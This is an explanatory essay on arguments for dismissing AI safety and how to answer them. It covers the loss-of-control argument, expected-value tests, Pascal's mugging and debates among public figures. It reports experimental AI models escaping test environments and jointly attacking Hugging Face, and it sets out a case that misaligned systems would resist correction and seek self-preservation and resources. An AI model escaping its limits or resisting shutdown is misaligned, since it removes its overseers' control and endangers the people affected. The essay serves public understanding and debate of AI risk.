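# Arguments that AI safety is not worth discussing, and how to answer them

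## What AI safety covers and how discussion of it has been refused

AI safety is research and policy meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It covers both current failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, and the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems. Universities, AI companies and government institutes work on it. Some of the field's opponents dispute its findings. Others think the subject does not deserve serious discussion because they consider the danger impossible, remote or a distraction from real problems, or because they see the warnings as a sales pitch by companies that say they fear it.

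Alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A very capable system can still be badly aligned, such as a trading program that makes its owner rich by breaking the law. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds them. Researchers still use "superintelligence" in this sense, but American officials now apply the term, or "SI" for short, to AI of any strength. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House said President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

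An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars or more, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Damage on that scale would be a catastrophe and clearly a matter for AI safety, but the world would presumably recover, so it would not count as an existential risk.

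### The argument for concern

People worry about AI for several reasons, including that criminals could misuse it and that a few firms could gain too much power through it. The argument people most often refuse to discuss is about losing control of AI, and it has six steps.

1. Developers will be able to build AI systems that match people across most intellectual work, and later systems that far exceed them, possibly soon.
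2. Developers will make these systems agents, which carry out long series of actions toward a goal, because agents are more useful than programs that wait for each instruction.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system has the goal its developers meant it to have. Developers train it by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and several different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training.
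4. A system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction. It cannot reach its goal once someone has switched it off, and money, computing power and extra copies of itself would help with almost any goal.
5. A capable enough system could succeed in resisting, and the harm could be enormous and permanent.
6. People can lower the danger by working on it beforehand, and may be unable to once such systems exist.

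The first five steps describe a danger, and the sixth makes it worth discussing, since there would be little to say about a disaster that nobody could prevent or make less severe.

Some of this is no longer only conjecture. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in 2026 that some of its experimental models had escaped from closed test environments, reached the internet and jointly attacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) traces much of that autumn's alarm to these events. They are relevant to the third and fourth steps because the models acted outside limits that their developers had set. They do not show that the models had a lasting goal of their own, and they provide little evidence for the fifth step. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the company fought off the attack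 with an open Chinese model, after the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its attempts to use them for defence (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the probability of catastrophe by this route is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

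Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance ends up at about 33%. At 50% a step the answer is about 3%, and at 10% a step it is one in 100,000. Moderate disagreements about each step therefore become very large disagreements about the overall probability, which is one reason informed people quote such different figures. The calculation leaves out every other route to disaster, and anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by splitting the story into more steps and lowering each probability a little. Still, it suggests that anyone who dismisses the risk as too improbable to discuss must be nearly certain that at least one step won't happen, or strongly doubt several. Even a one in 100,000 chance of losing eight billion lives comes to 80,000 expected deaths, although many people distrust, with some reason, calculations that multiply tiny guessed odds by vast stakes.

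Other refusals don't dispute the probability. A person can accept the first five steps and deny the sixth because they think nothing useful can be done yet. The charge that the warnings are a sales pitch is a claim about the people who make the argument, and it contradicts none of the six steps.

### Low risk, lower priority, or no discussion at all

In September 2026 three prominent men took positions on AI risk that a casual listener might have mistaken for the same one. Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, described the risks of AI as overblown. Delangue told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

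Huang claimed that the risk is smaller than advertised, which implies that somebody has assessed it. That claim is open to evidence, and a person who holds it can say what would change his mind. Delangue ranked concentrated power above loss of control as a priority for governments, a view he could hold even if he thought loss of control quite likely. Both men were taking part in the discussion of AI safety, whether or not they saw it that way, and both could be right. If the fear is a hoax, as Trump called it, there is no reason to estimate the risk or rank it against others, and the only thing left to investigate is who is behind the hoax.

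Dismissal, the last of these kinds of refusal, can be reasonable. No one is obliged to consider every prediction of disaster, since attention is limited and some discussion does harm. But a dismissal needs a reason not to discuss the subject. A reason to think the risk is low is not enough, because people routinely discuss, insure against and regulate risks they consider low.

These positions are easy to confuse in conversation. On 14 September, Huang was giving a live interview at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, when Trump called. Huang put him on speaker, and they agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI. Trump then assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over", according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). A listener could have attributed either man's view to both of them.

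### Refusals in 1950 and 2023

Refusal to discuss AI safety is older than the field itself. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) lists objections to the idea that machines might think. The mathematician Alan Turing called one of them "Heads in the Sand". It holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". Turing noted that people seldom say this so openly. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectual people, who value the power of thinking more than others do and like to base human superiority on it. He did not think the objection substantial enough to need refuting, and wrote that "consolation would be more appropriate". He later added that people who held it would probably not be interested in any criteria for deciding whether a machine thinks.

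That last remark still describes many dismissals, in which no test would count. The rest applies less well, because Turing was writing about whether machines can think, not whether they are dangerous, and his objector concludes that they can't think because the prospect is dreadful. Most people who now dismiss AI risk feel no dread, so quoting Turing doesn't answer them. Turing also refused a question himself, but he contributed to the subject by offering a better one. He believed "Can machines think?" to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and replaced it with the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking questions.

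A less considered case came from a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute had just called on AI companies to pause their largest experiments. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, about the letter. He then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that has long warned of superintelligence, as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) describes how she and several other people in the room laughed. She remarked on his delivery. Doocy said that it sounded crazy, and asked whether it was. She replied that a comprehensive process was in place, and soon afterwards moved on, thanking him for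 the drama.

The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes his full sentence, which said that extinction was the most likely result of building a "superhumanly smart AI" under anything like current circumstances. Doocy left out the part about superhuman intelligence, so the room was laughing at a cruder claim than Yudkowsky's.

Laughter is weak evidence of a settled view, and Jean-Pierre also said in the same exchange that the administration was taking the matter very seriously. In support, she cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 document on civil rights, privacy and the safety of systems already in use, which did not address the question she had been asked. Two months later, on 31 May, a reporter in the same room asked about a new statement from the Center for AI Safety that AI could lead to human extinction. John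 Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, said that the administration was taking this "extremely seriously". The claim was much the same as before, but the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the new statement, which probably explains part of the change in tone.

### The "hoax" posts of September 2026 and what followed

Donald Trump is the most powerful person yet to dismiss the subject. On Saturday 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI, citing the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, echoed him. On Monday Trump answered with six posts on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia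 or the "Global Warming Scam", and that a "SICK conspiracy" was at work against AI and data centres. He also wrote that the only guardrail the technology needed was a strong and smart president.

Along with the insults, Trump made an argument by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) quotes the passage at length. The question is fair, but the answer need not favour him, because people who ask for rules that would hurt their own business are, on the face of it, more believable than people who ask for rules that would help it. Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

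Trump's own government was talking to China about AI within ten days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries. Trump's public position did not change. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on 24 September he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Roytburg saw a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy. On 26 September the two governments announced plans to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

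Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". The next day, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Neither side had explained how this would work when Udinmwen wrote *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) on 28 November. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

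Trump's posts dismissed the whole field of AI safety as a hoax, and his officials then negotiated over parts of it. Keeping a human in charge of military decisions is AI safety by any ordinary definition, and so is warning a rival when a system misbehaves. The negotiations don't amount to a retraction, because a government can want an incident hotline without believing that AI might exterminate anyone, and the November understanding is so far known only from officials' descriptions. But someone answering a person who repeats the word "hoax" can fairly cite the negotiations as evidence that the subject merits discussion, though not that a takeover is likely.

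### Where refusal comes from

Trump is not typical. Critics on the right usually talk about progress and competition with China, and Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Critics on the left more often make the distraction argument, that concern about future catastrophe takes attention or resources from harms AI does now. Within the industry, Andrew Ng, who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

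Critics of the industry suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI gain from public fear, because it excites investors and leads to rules that only rich incumbents can afford to follow. Trump thinks the same rules would bankrupt those companies, but he and the critics both conclude that the warnings can't be trusted. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Musk, himself an owner of a frontier AI company, called the uproar over the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon a "psy op (for lack of a better term)". Within a week he was backing Amodei's call to slow down.

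## Finding out which objection is being made

People who refuse to discuss AI safety often give several reasons at once, and a good answer to one may not address the others. For example, someone who thinks the AI companies are lying will not care how fast the technology is improving. So it helps to find out exactly what the objector denies before answering, and a little arithmetic makes this easier.

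### When discussion is worth its cost

Discussing a danger is worthwhile if

p × r × L > c

Here p is the probability of catastrophe, r is the share of that risk which discussion and research can remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and c is the good that the same attention could do elsewhere. Suppose p and r are both 0.1%, and L is the eight billion people now alive. The left side, p × r × L, is then 0.001 × 0.001 × 8,000,000,000, or 8,000 expected lives. "Expected" means that this is an average over all possible outcomes, since the work has a one in a million chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody.

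The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, does a similar calculation and gets a far larger answer. He writes that mathematicians would save over eight million expected lives if they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%. Gowers subtracts 0.1 percentage points from the total probability, whereas r is a share of the existing risk. When p is 0.1%, the two readings differ by a factor of a thousand, so it is worth checking which one a speaker means.

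Even a large expected benefit has to be compared with the cost c, which must be in the same units as L and include whatever else the same people and money could have done. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, it can save 8,000 lives for $40 million. Safety work that cost more than $40 million and removed only a thousandth of a one-in-a-thousand risk would be a poor use of the money.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, works out a fuller version for a whole economy, counting only people now alive. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of an average person's consumption. Jones starts from a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade and assumes that money could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On those assumptions,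 the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5%, it is still 8.3%.

These sums are startling, and they depend heavily on a guess about how much spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's model, spending nothing is right only when the risk is low and the way of reducing it is ineffective. If the other starting assumptions stay the same, Jones's simplified formula gives zero spending at a risk of about a third of 1%, so the 0.1% risk in the example above would justify no spending. But talking about the risk costs far less than a tenth of GDP, and without that discussion nobody could tell whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%.

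### Pascal's mugging

If a loss can be as large as anyone likes, multiplying it by its probability can justify anything, even when the probability is tiny. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky gave it in 2007.

Bostrom (2009) tells the story as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, which makes the expected return 100 happy days. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he hands it over. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

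Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* sets its version of Bostrom's story in a pub, with human extinction at stake. A stranger tells Pascal's descendant that a plague is coming, and that buying a £2 pint will keep a vaccine factory running. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the pint a one in a million chance of stopping it, for a combined chance of one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future if humanity survives, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. This version is more uncomfortable than Bostrom's because the figure for future people comes from real research on existential risk.

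The figure of "8,000 expected lives" doesn't rely on the same trick, though a sceptic may fairly suspect that it does. People insure against risks with a probability of one in a thousand, and L is the actual population of the world, which the speaker cannot inflate to make up for a weak case. The chance that the work makes the difference is only one in a million, but that is ten billion times the chance that Pascal gave his mugger. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, because a single ballot hardly ever decides an election, yet few people consider voting a swindle. The comparison holds only if there is some evidence for p, since voters at least know that an election is taking place.

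The objection does apply when nobody can give a reason for p beyond a reluctance to say zero, or when the case fails unless L includes trillions of people not yet born. In either case, someone defending AI safety should drop the argument. An objector who sincerely puts the risk at one in a trillion is right, by this test, not to spend time on it, because even research that removed all of the risk would save less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. The only thing left to discuss with that person is why they put the risk so low.

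### Which quantity the objector disputes

Most dismissals dispute one of the four quantities or the evidence for it.

| Dismissal | What the objector disputes | What would have to be true to justify silence |
|---|---|---|
| AI could not become dangerous | p | The probability is practically zero |
| It is too early | r | Nothing people do now will help later |
| Past alarms were false | The evidence for p | Today's warnings have no better support than the failed ones |
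| It distracts from present harms | c | Attention really does move, and its loss does more harm than the safety work prevents |
| Safety talk costs progress | c | The lost benefits outweigh the reduction in risk |
| The warnings are hype or self-interest | The evidence for p | The case depends on the word of the people giving the warnings |
| The debate is pointless or harmful | r | Discussion removes no risk, or adds to it |
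| Smarter machines ought to replace us | L | Human extinction would be no great loss |

The table leaves out "the risk is low", which was Huang's position, because it only makes the left side of the test smaller. Dividing p by ten, for example, reduces 8,000 expected lives to 800. To conclude "do not discuss it", the objector needs another premise, such as that nothing can be done or that the discussion takes more attention than its benefits justify. Many people hold such a premise without having stated it, even to themselves, and asking for it is often more productive than arguing about p.

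When it isn't clear which quantity is in dispute, one can grant them to the objector one at a time.

1. Ask what people should stop doing. The objector may only want a particular law dropped, which is not a dismissal.
2. Ask the objector to suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If discussion would then be worthwhile, the dispute is about p, and evidence about AI systems is relevant.
3. If the answer is still no, add the supposition that research could halve the risk. A change of mind here means that the dispute is about r.
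4. If that changes nothing either, ask what the discussion costs and who pays for it.
5. If the objector can't name a cost, the complaint is probably about the people giving the warnings or the way they talk, or else the objector does not think the outcome would be bad. Better estimates won't help with any of these.

People don't always know why they object to discussing AI safety, and some will change their reason partway through the conversation. It is reasonable to ask which reason they would keep if they could keep only one.

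### How other writers have sorted the objections

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes three kinds of "but" that occur to technical audiences (quoted in Yampolskiy, *AI Risk Skepticism*, 2021). Some people deny that the problem is real. Others deflect, accepting the problem but arguing against working on it because it is unsolvable, less important than something else, or better left unmentioned. The rest propose an instant solution, such as shutting the AI in a box.

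This fits the test quite well. People in denial dispute p, people who deflect dispute r or c, and people with an instant solution believe that a small effort would remove nearly all the risk. The word "deflection" is a problem because it implies evasion, and someone who thinks that pandemics deserve the money more is making a necessary comparison.

Russell had a low opinion of the objections. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes him as allowing that reasonable ones might exist, but adding that he had "yet to see such an objection". Some deserved this, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, which he reports in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article he based on the book. But he also guesses at the objectors' motives. When a panel of AI researchers wrote that superhuman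 robots were probably not even possible, Russell complained, fairly, that they gave no evidence, and then attributed their view mainly to "tribalism". Later in the article, he objects when Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, attributes the warnings to fear of the unknown. Russell rightly calls that an ad hominem argument, but his own charge of tribalism was also ad hominem.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is more thorough. He lists about 35 objections under six headings: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The list is a good checklist that leaves out few dismissals, but it is a poor guide to answering them, because he gives nearly every objection only a few lines and treats it as a mistake. To people who say that safety research can't be done yet, he answers that researchers, himself included, have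 published a good deal of it. But this doesn't show that the research reduces the risk, which was the point in dispute. To people who think superintelligence is impossible, he answers that even the tiniest probability becomes decisive when multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", which is a form of Pascal's mugging.

The "bias" heading is the most harmful. Yampolskiy uses it for the claim that most AI researchers are not worried, which a survey can check, and the claim that safety work slows research down, which is an ordinary claim about c. He proposes education as the remedy, because he thinks it "difficult for a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. This implies that anyone who remains unconvinced has not studied enough or is not sharp, which makes the case for concern as immune to criticism as the dismissals that no test would count against.

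Gowers sorts arguments into layers by how far the debate has gone. The bottom layer contains the objections people think of first, the next contains the standard replies, and the one above contains responses to those replies. He admits that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer. He is unsure how worried to be, and he asks sceptics only to recognise that replies exist and that they need to answer them, not to change their minds. People who give only the standard replies also need to answer the responses to them.

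*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) traces disagreements about AI to the premises behind them, and deliberately does not judge whether the arguments are sound. It used language models to break down what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast into chains of premises, which could be definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, or values. It then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that do not depend on another disagreement. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, present facts 19.0% and values 11.1%.

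One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the fears are overblown, and Yampolskiy. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy argues in his interview that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, which is close to an objection on his own 2021 list. If he is right, r is tiny for research on control, but not for deciding against building such a system.

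These percentages are a reason to ask "how would that work?" and "what do you expect to happen, and by when?" before assuming that a dismissal reflects a clash of values. Asking about unstated premises is also worthwhile, since 76% of the conclusions about AI depended on at least one. However, the figures come from guests who were willing to talk about AI at length, and people who refuse to discuss it may differ. Another limitation is that language models did the sorting, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and had no reservations about 196.

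### Does ignorance explain the doubt?

Yampolskiy's idea that sceptics don't know the literature can be tested. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 10% (111 people) replied, two-thirds of them academics. Larger surveys had asked thousands of researchers how likely a catastrophe was, but not why they gave the answers they did. Field asked how well respondents knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Each respondent then read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again.

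Of the respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the reasoning behind the fourth step of the argument for concern, that systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Another 21% said they knew the term at least fairly well, though Field's summary gives the impression that only 21% had heard of it.

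People who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may therefore come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and it could easily have arisen in other ways. People who are already worried about AI tend to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme, and they were very likely both familiar with the ideas and concerned. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so sceptics could use the same reasoning to argue that concern comes from not understanding the engineering.

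People can also have the idea without knowing the term. While 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AIs. Only the randomly assigned reading was designed to show cause and effect, and it had no significant effect. That is weak evidence against education, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. Field also acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

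Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, and someone who says the risks are overstated may still want researchers to take them seriously.

### Taking one article apart

On 14 September 2026, the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, the science writer Philip Ball published a much better case against alarm about AI. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that AI is dangerous and calls for urgent legislation on fraud, deepfakes and other present harms. Addressing these harms is part of AI safety in the broad sense. But Ball dismisses talk of extinction, with several claims that need different answers.

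One objection is that talk of existential risk from AI is a distraction. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, for the view that existential claims may act as a smokescreen for real dangers. This objection depends on whether people who hear about extinction care less about fraud and deepfakes, which researchers have tested by experiment.

Another claim, which appears under the headline, is that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Assessing this claim requires knowing whose predictions are meant, what they were about, and whose predictions they are being compared with. Prospect recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who now warns of extinction, once said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, argues that the people with the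 wildest-sounding forecasts have been right for a decade, while the sceptics kept predicting that progress would stop. Each side can cite embarrassing mistakes by the other, but such examples don't show how accurate either side has been overall. Even a thoroughly bad record would only justify distrusting a forecaster's p, not setting p to zero.

Ball also argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable about AI. That matters if a claim would be weaker coming from a stranger, as is the case for one of his targets. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and Ball is right to complain that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger got the number. Without a derivation, readers have only Hubinger's judgement to rely on.

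When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. Ball replies that he could have made up that story himself, with no inside knowledge. If so, Coxon's employment history doesn't matter, and the story has to be judged on the evidence. Ball also addresses the evidence, citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that the engineers could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. This is a serious argument that we can learn little about p from the incident. It is also a criticism of a company's safety precautions, and so a contribution to the discussion of AI safety.

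Three weeks later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball wrote that the real counter-argument concerns how the claims are framed, not the numbers or probabilities. Taken literally, his objection falls outside the test, because no value of p would answer it. He has a point, since readers are less likely to ask who left a model a way out when journalists report that it has "gone rogue". But one can accept Ball's description of the incident, hold OpenAI entirely responsible, and still ask how much damage a more capable model could do after the same mistake.

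## Answering the claim that AI could not become dangerous

Some people would say that even a more capable model could not do great damage, because AI is not the kind of thing that becomes dangerous. In the test p × r × L > c, they put p at practically zero. Four claims can lead to this view, and they deny different steps of the argument about losing control of AI.

- Intelligence is not one quantity that can grow without limit, so nobody will build a superintelligence (step 1).
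- Machines have no will or drive to dominate, so they have no reason to resist correction (steps 3 and 4).
- People would not build a dangerous system (steps 1 and 2).
- People could intervene in time (step 5).

A sceptic needs only one of these four claims to be nearly certain, but none of them rules out misuse, where a person supplies the bad intentions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used an AI system meant for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any already known. The system needed no will of its own to design them. Nobody made the molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction.

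### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Probably the first full exchange on whether machines could be dangerous in their own right appeared in the journal *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), opened it with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued against the idea that a machine can never surpass the people who made it. One of his examples was a draughts program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, which improved with practice and could beat Samuel after some hours of play.

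Wiener worried about machines' speed as much as their skill. People might work out what a machine is doing too late to stop it, like a driver who sees a wall but can't brake in time. If nobody can stop a machine once it has started, he argued, its users had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales and ghost stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

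Samuel answered in the same journal a few months later, under the same title with "A Refutation" added. He wrote that a machine has no will and does not work by magic, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or lesser ones it derives from those using the programmer's rules. He accepted that programs might one day change their own rules, and that a machine might design a better machine, but only after someone had told them how.

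This does not refute Wiener, whose warning never depended on the machine having a will. He feared a machine that, like the monkey's paw, would faithfully carry out a badly chosen instruction, and the machine Samuel described would do that.

Samuel's phrase "put in" also fits today's language models poorly. Their developers put in an enormous body of text and a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody writes the rules that result. Nothing comes out by magic, but that no longer means anyone knows what went in. Even Samuel's own program worked out how much weight to give each feature of the board, although he supplied the list of features. Someone who says that AI "only does what we program it to do" is applying Samuel's argument to a kind of program that hardly existed when he made it.

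### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, is today the best-known defender of a position like Samuel's. He expressed scepticism about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In 2023 he complained that people who fear it start from a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another". Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the passage with broad approval.

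On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate after reading some of Pinker's social media posts. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), because he thinks debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport. He stood by his view that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", beginning with the one in which a machine that makes paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. He gave his reasons, and Alexander answered them on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). On 23 November Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

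Alexander and Pinker agree on more than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards points in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, observes that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies liable for harm, and in the subtitle of his November essay he promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". So he contributes to AI safety in the broad sense and dismisses one part of it, the fear that AI will exterminate humanity. Anyone who cites him as an authority for ignoring the whole subject goes further than he does.

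### Whether intelligence is a quantity

In his letter, Pinker objects that many people treat intelligence as a quantity of power. They start with animals, move up through dull and clever humans to AI, and extrapolate to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. His points about scale and knowledge need separate answers.

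On scale, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just short of human ability.

Alexander also argues that mental abilities tend to rise together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call g, and he cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He says this holds across generations of AI models too, with the models that translate best also writing the best sonnets and making the best political forecasts.

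This evidence is weaker than it looks, because correlations between abilities describe how a group varies and may not hold for a mind unlike any in the group. AI models' abilities may also be correlated simply because each generation has generally had more data and computing power than the last, which would improve almost everything at once. If that is the reason, though, abilities should keep rising together as long as developers keep adding data and computing power.

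Other critics reject the idea of a scale of intelligence altogether. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He notes that the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in 1923 as whatever intelligence tests test, and that two AI researchers who collected definitions from experts found about 70. Brock offers no definition of his own. The philosopher Tim Crane takes a similar view in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026).

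They may be right, but the argument for concern can do without a scale. Write s(A, t) for how well system A does task t. A is more capable than B if

s(A, t) ≥ s(B, t) for every task t, and s(A, t) > s(B, t) for at least one

This puts GPT-6 above GPT-3 without measuring either on a single scale. It also leaves many pairs unranked, including current AI systems and people, since each still does some things better than the other. Robbins is right to ask "Smarter at what?" For safety, a reasonable answer is a fairly short list of tasks, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people, making money and carrying out long plans. A system that far exceeded people at these would be dangerous even if it could not fold a shirt.

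Pinker's point does rule out predicting the powers of a superintelligence by extrapolating from mouse to chimpanzee to Einstein. Success at mathematics is also poor evidence that a system could organise a coup. But the definition of superintelligence has never included omniscience, and a system can far exceed people without knowing everything.

### Pinker's predictions about language models

Alexander also says that Pinker has doubted further progress at each stage since 2019, when OpenAI's latest model was GPT-2. His clearest example comes from a 2022 email debate that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in a blog post, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022). Aaronson writes that Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

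Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, had found one of the blunders. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected later models to get this right, and Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 answered correctly with ease. Alexander adds that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

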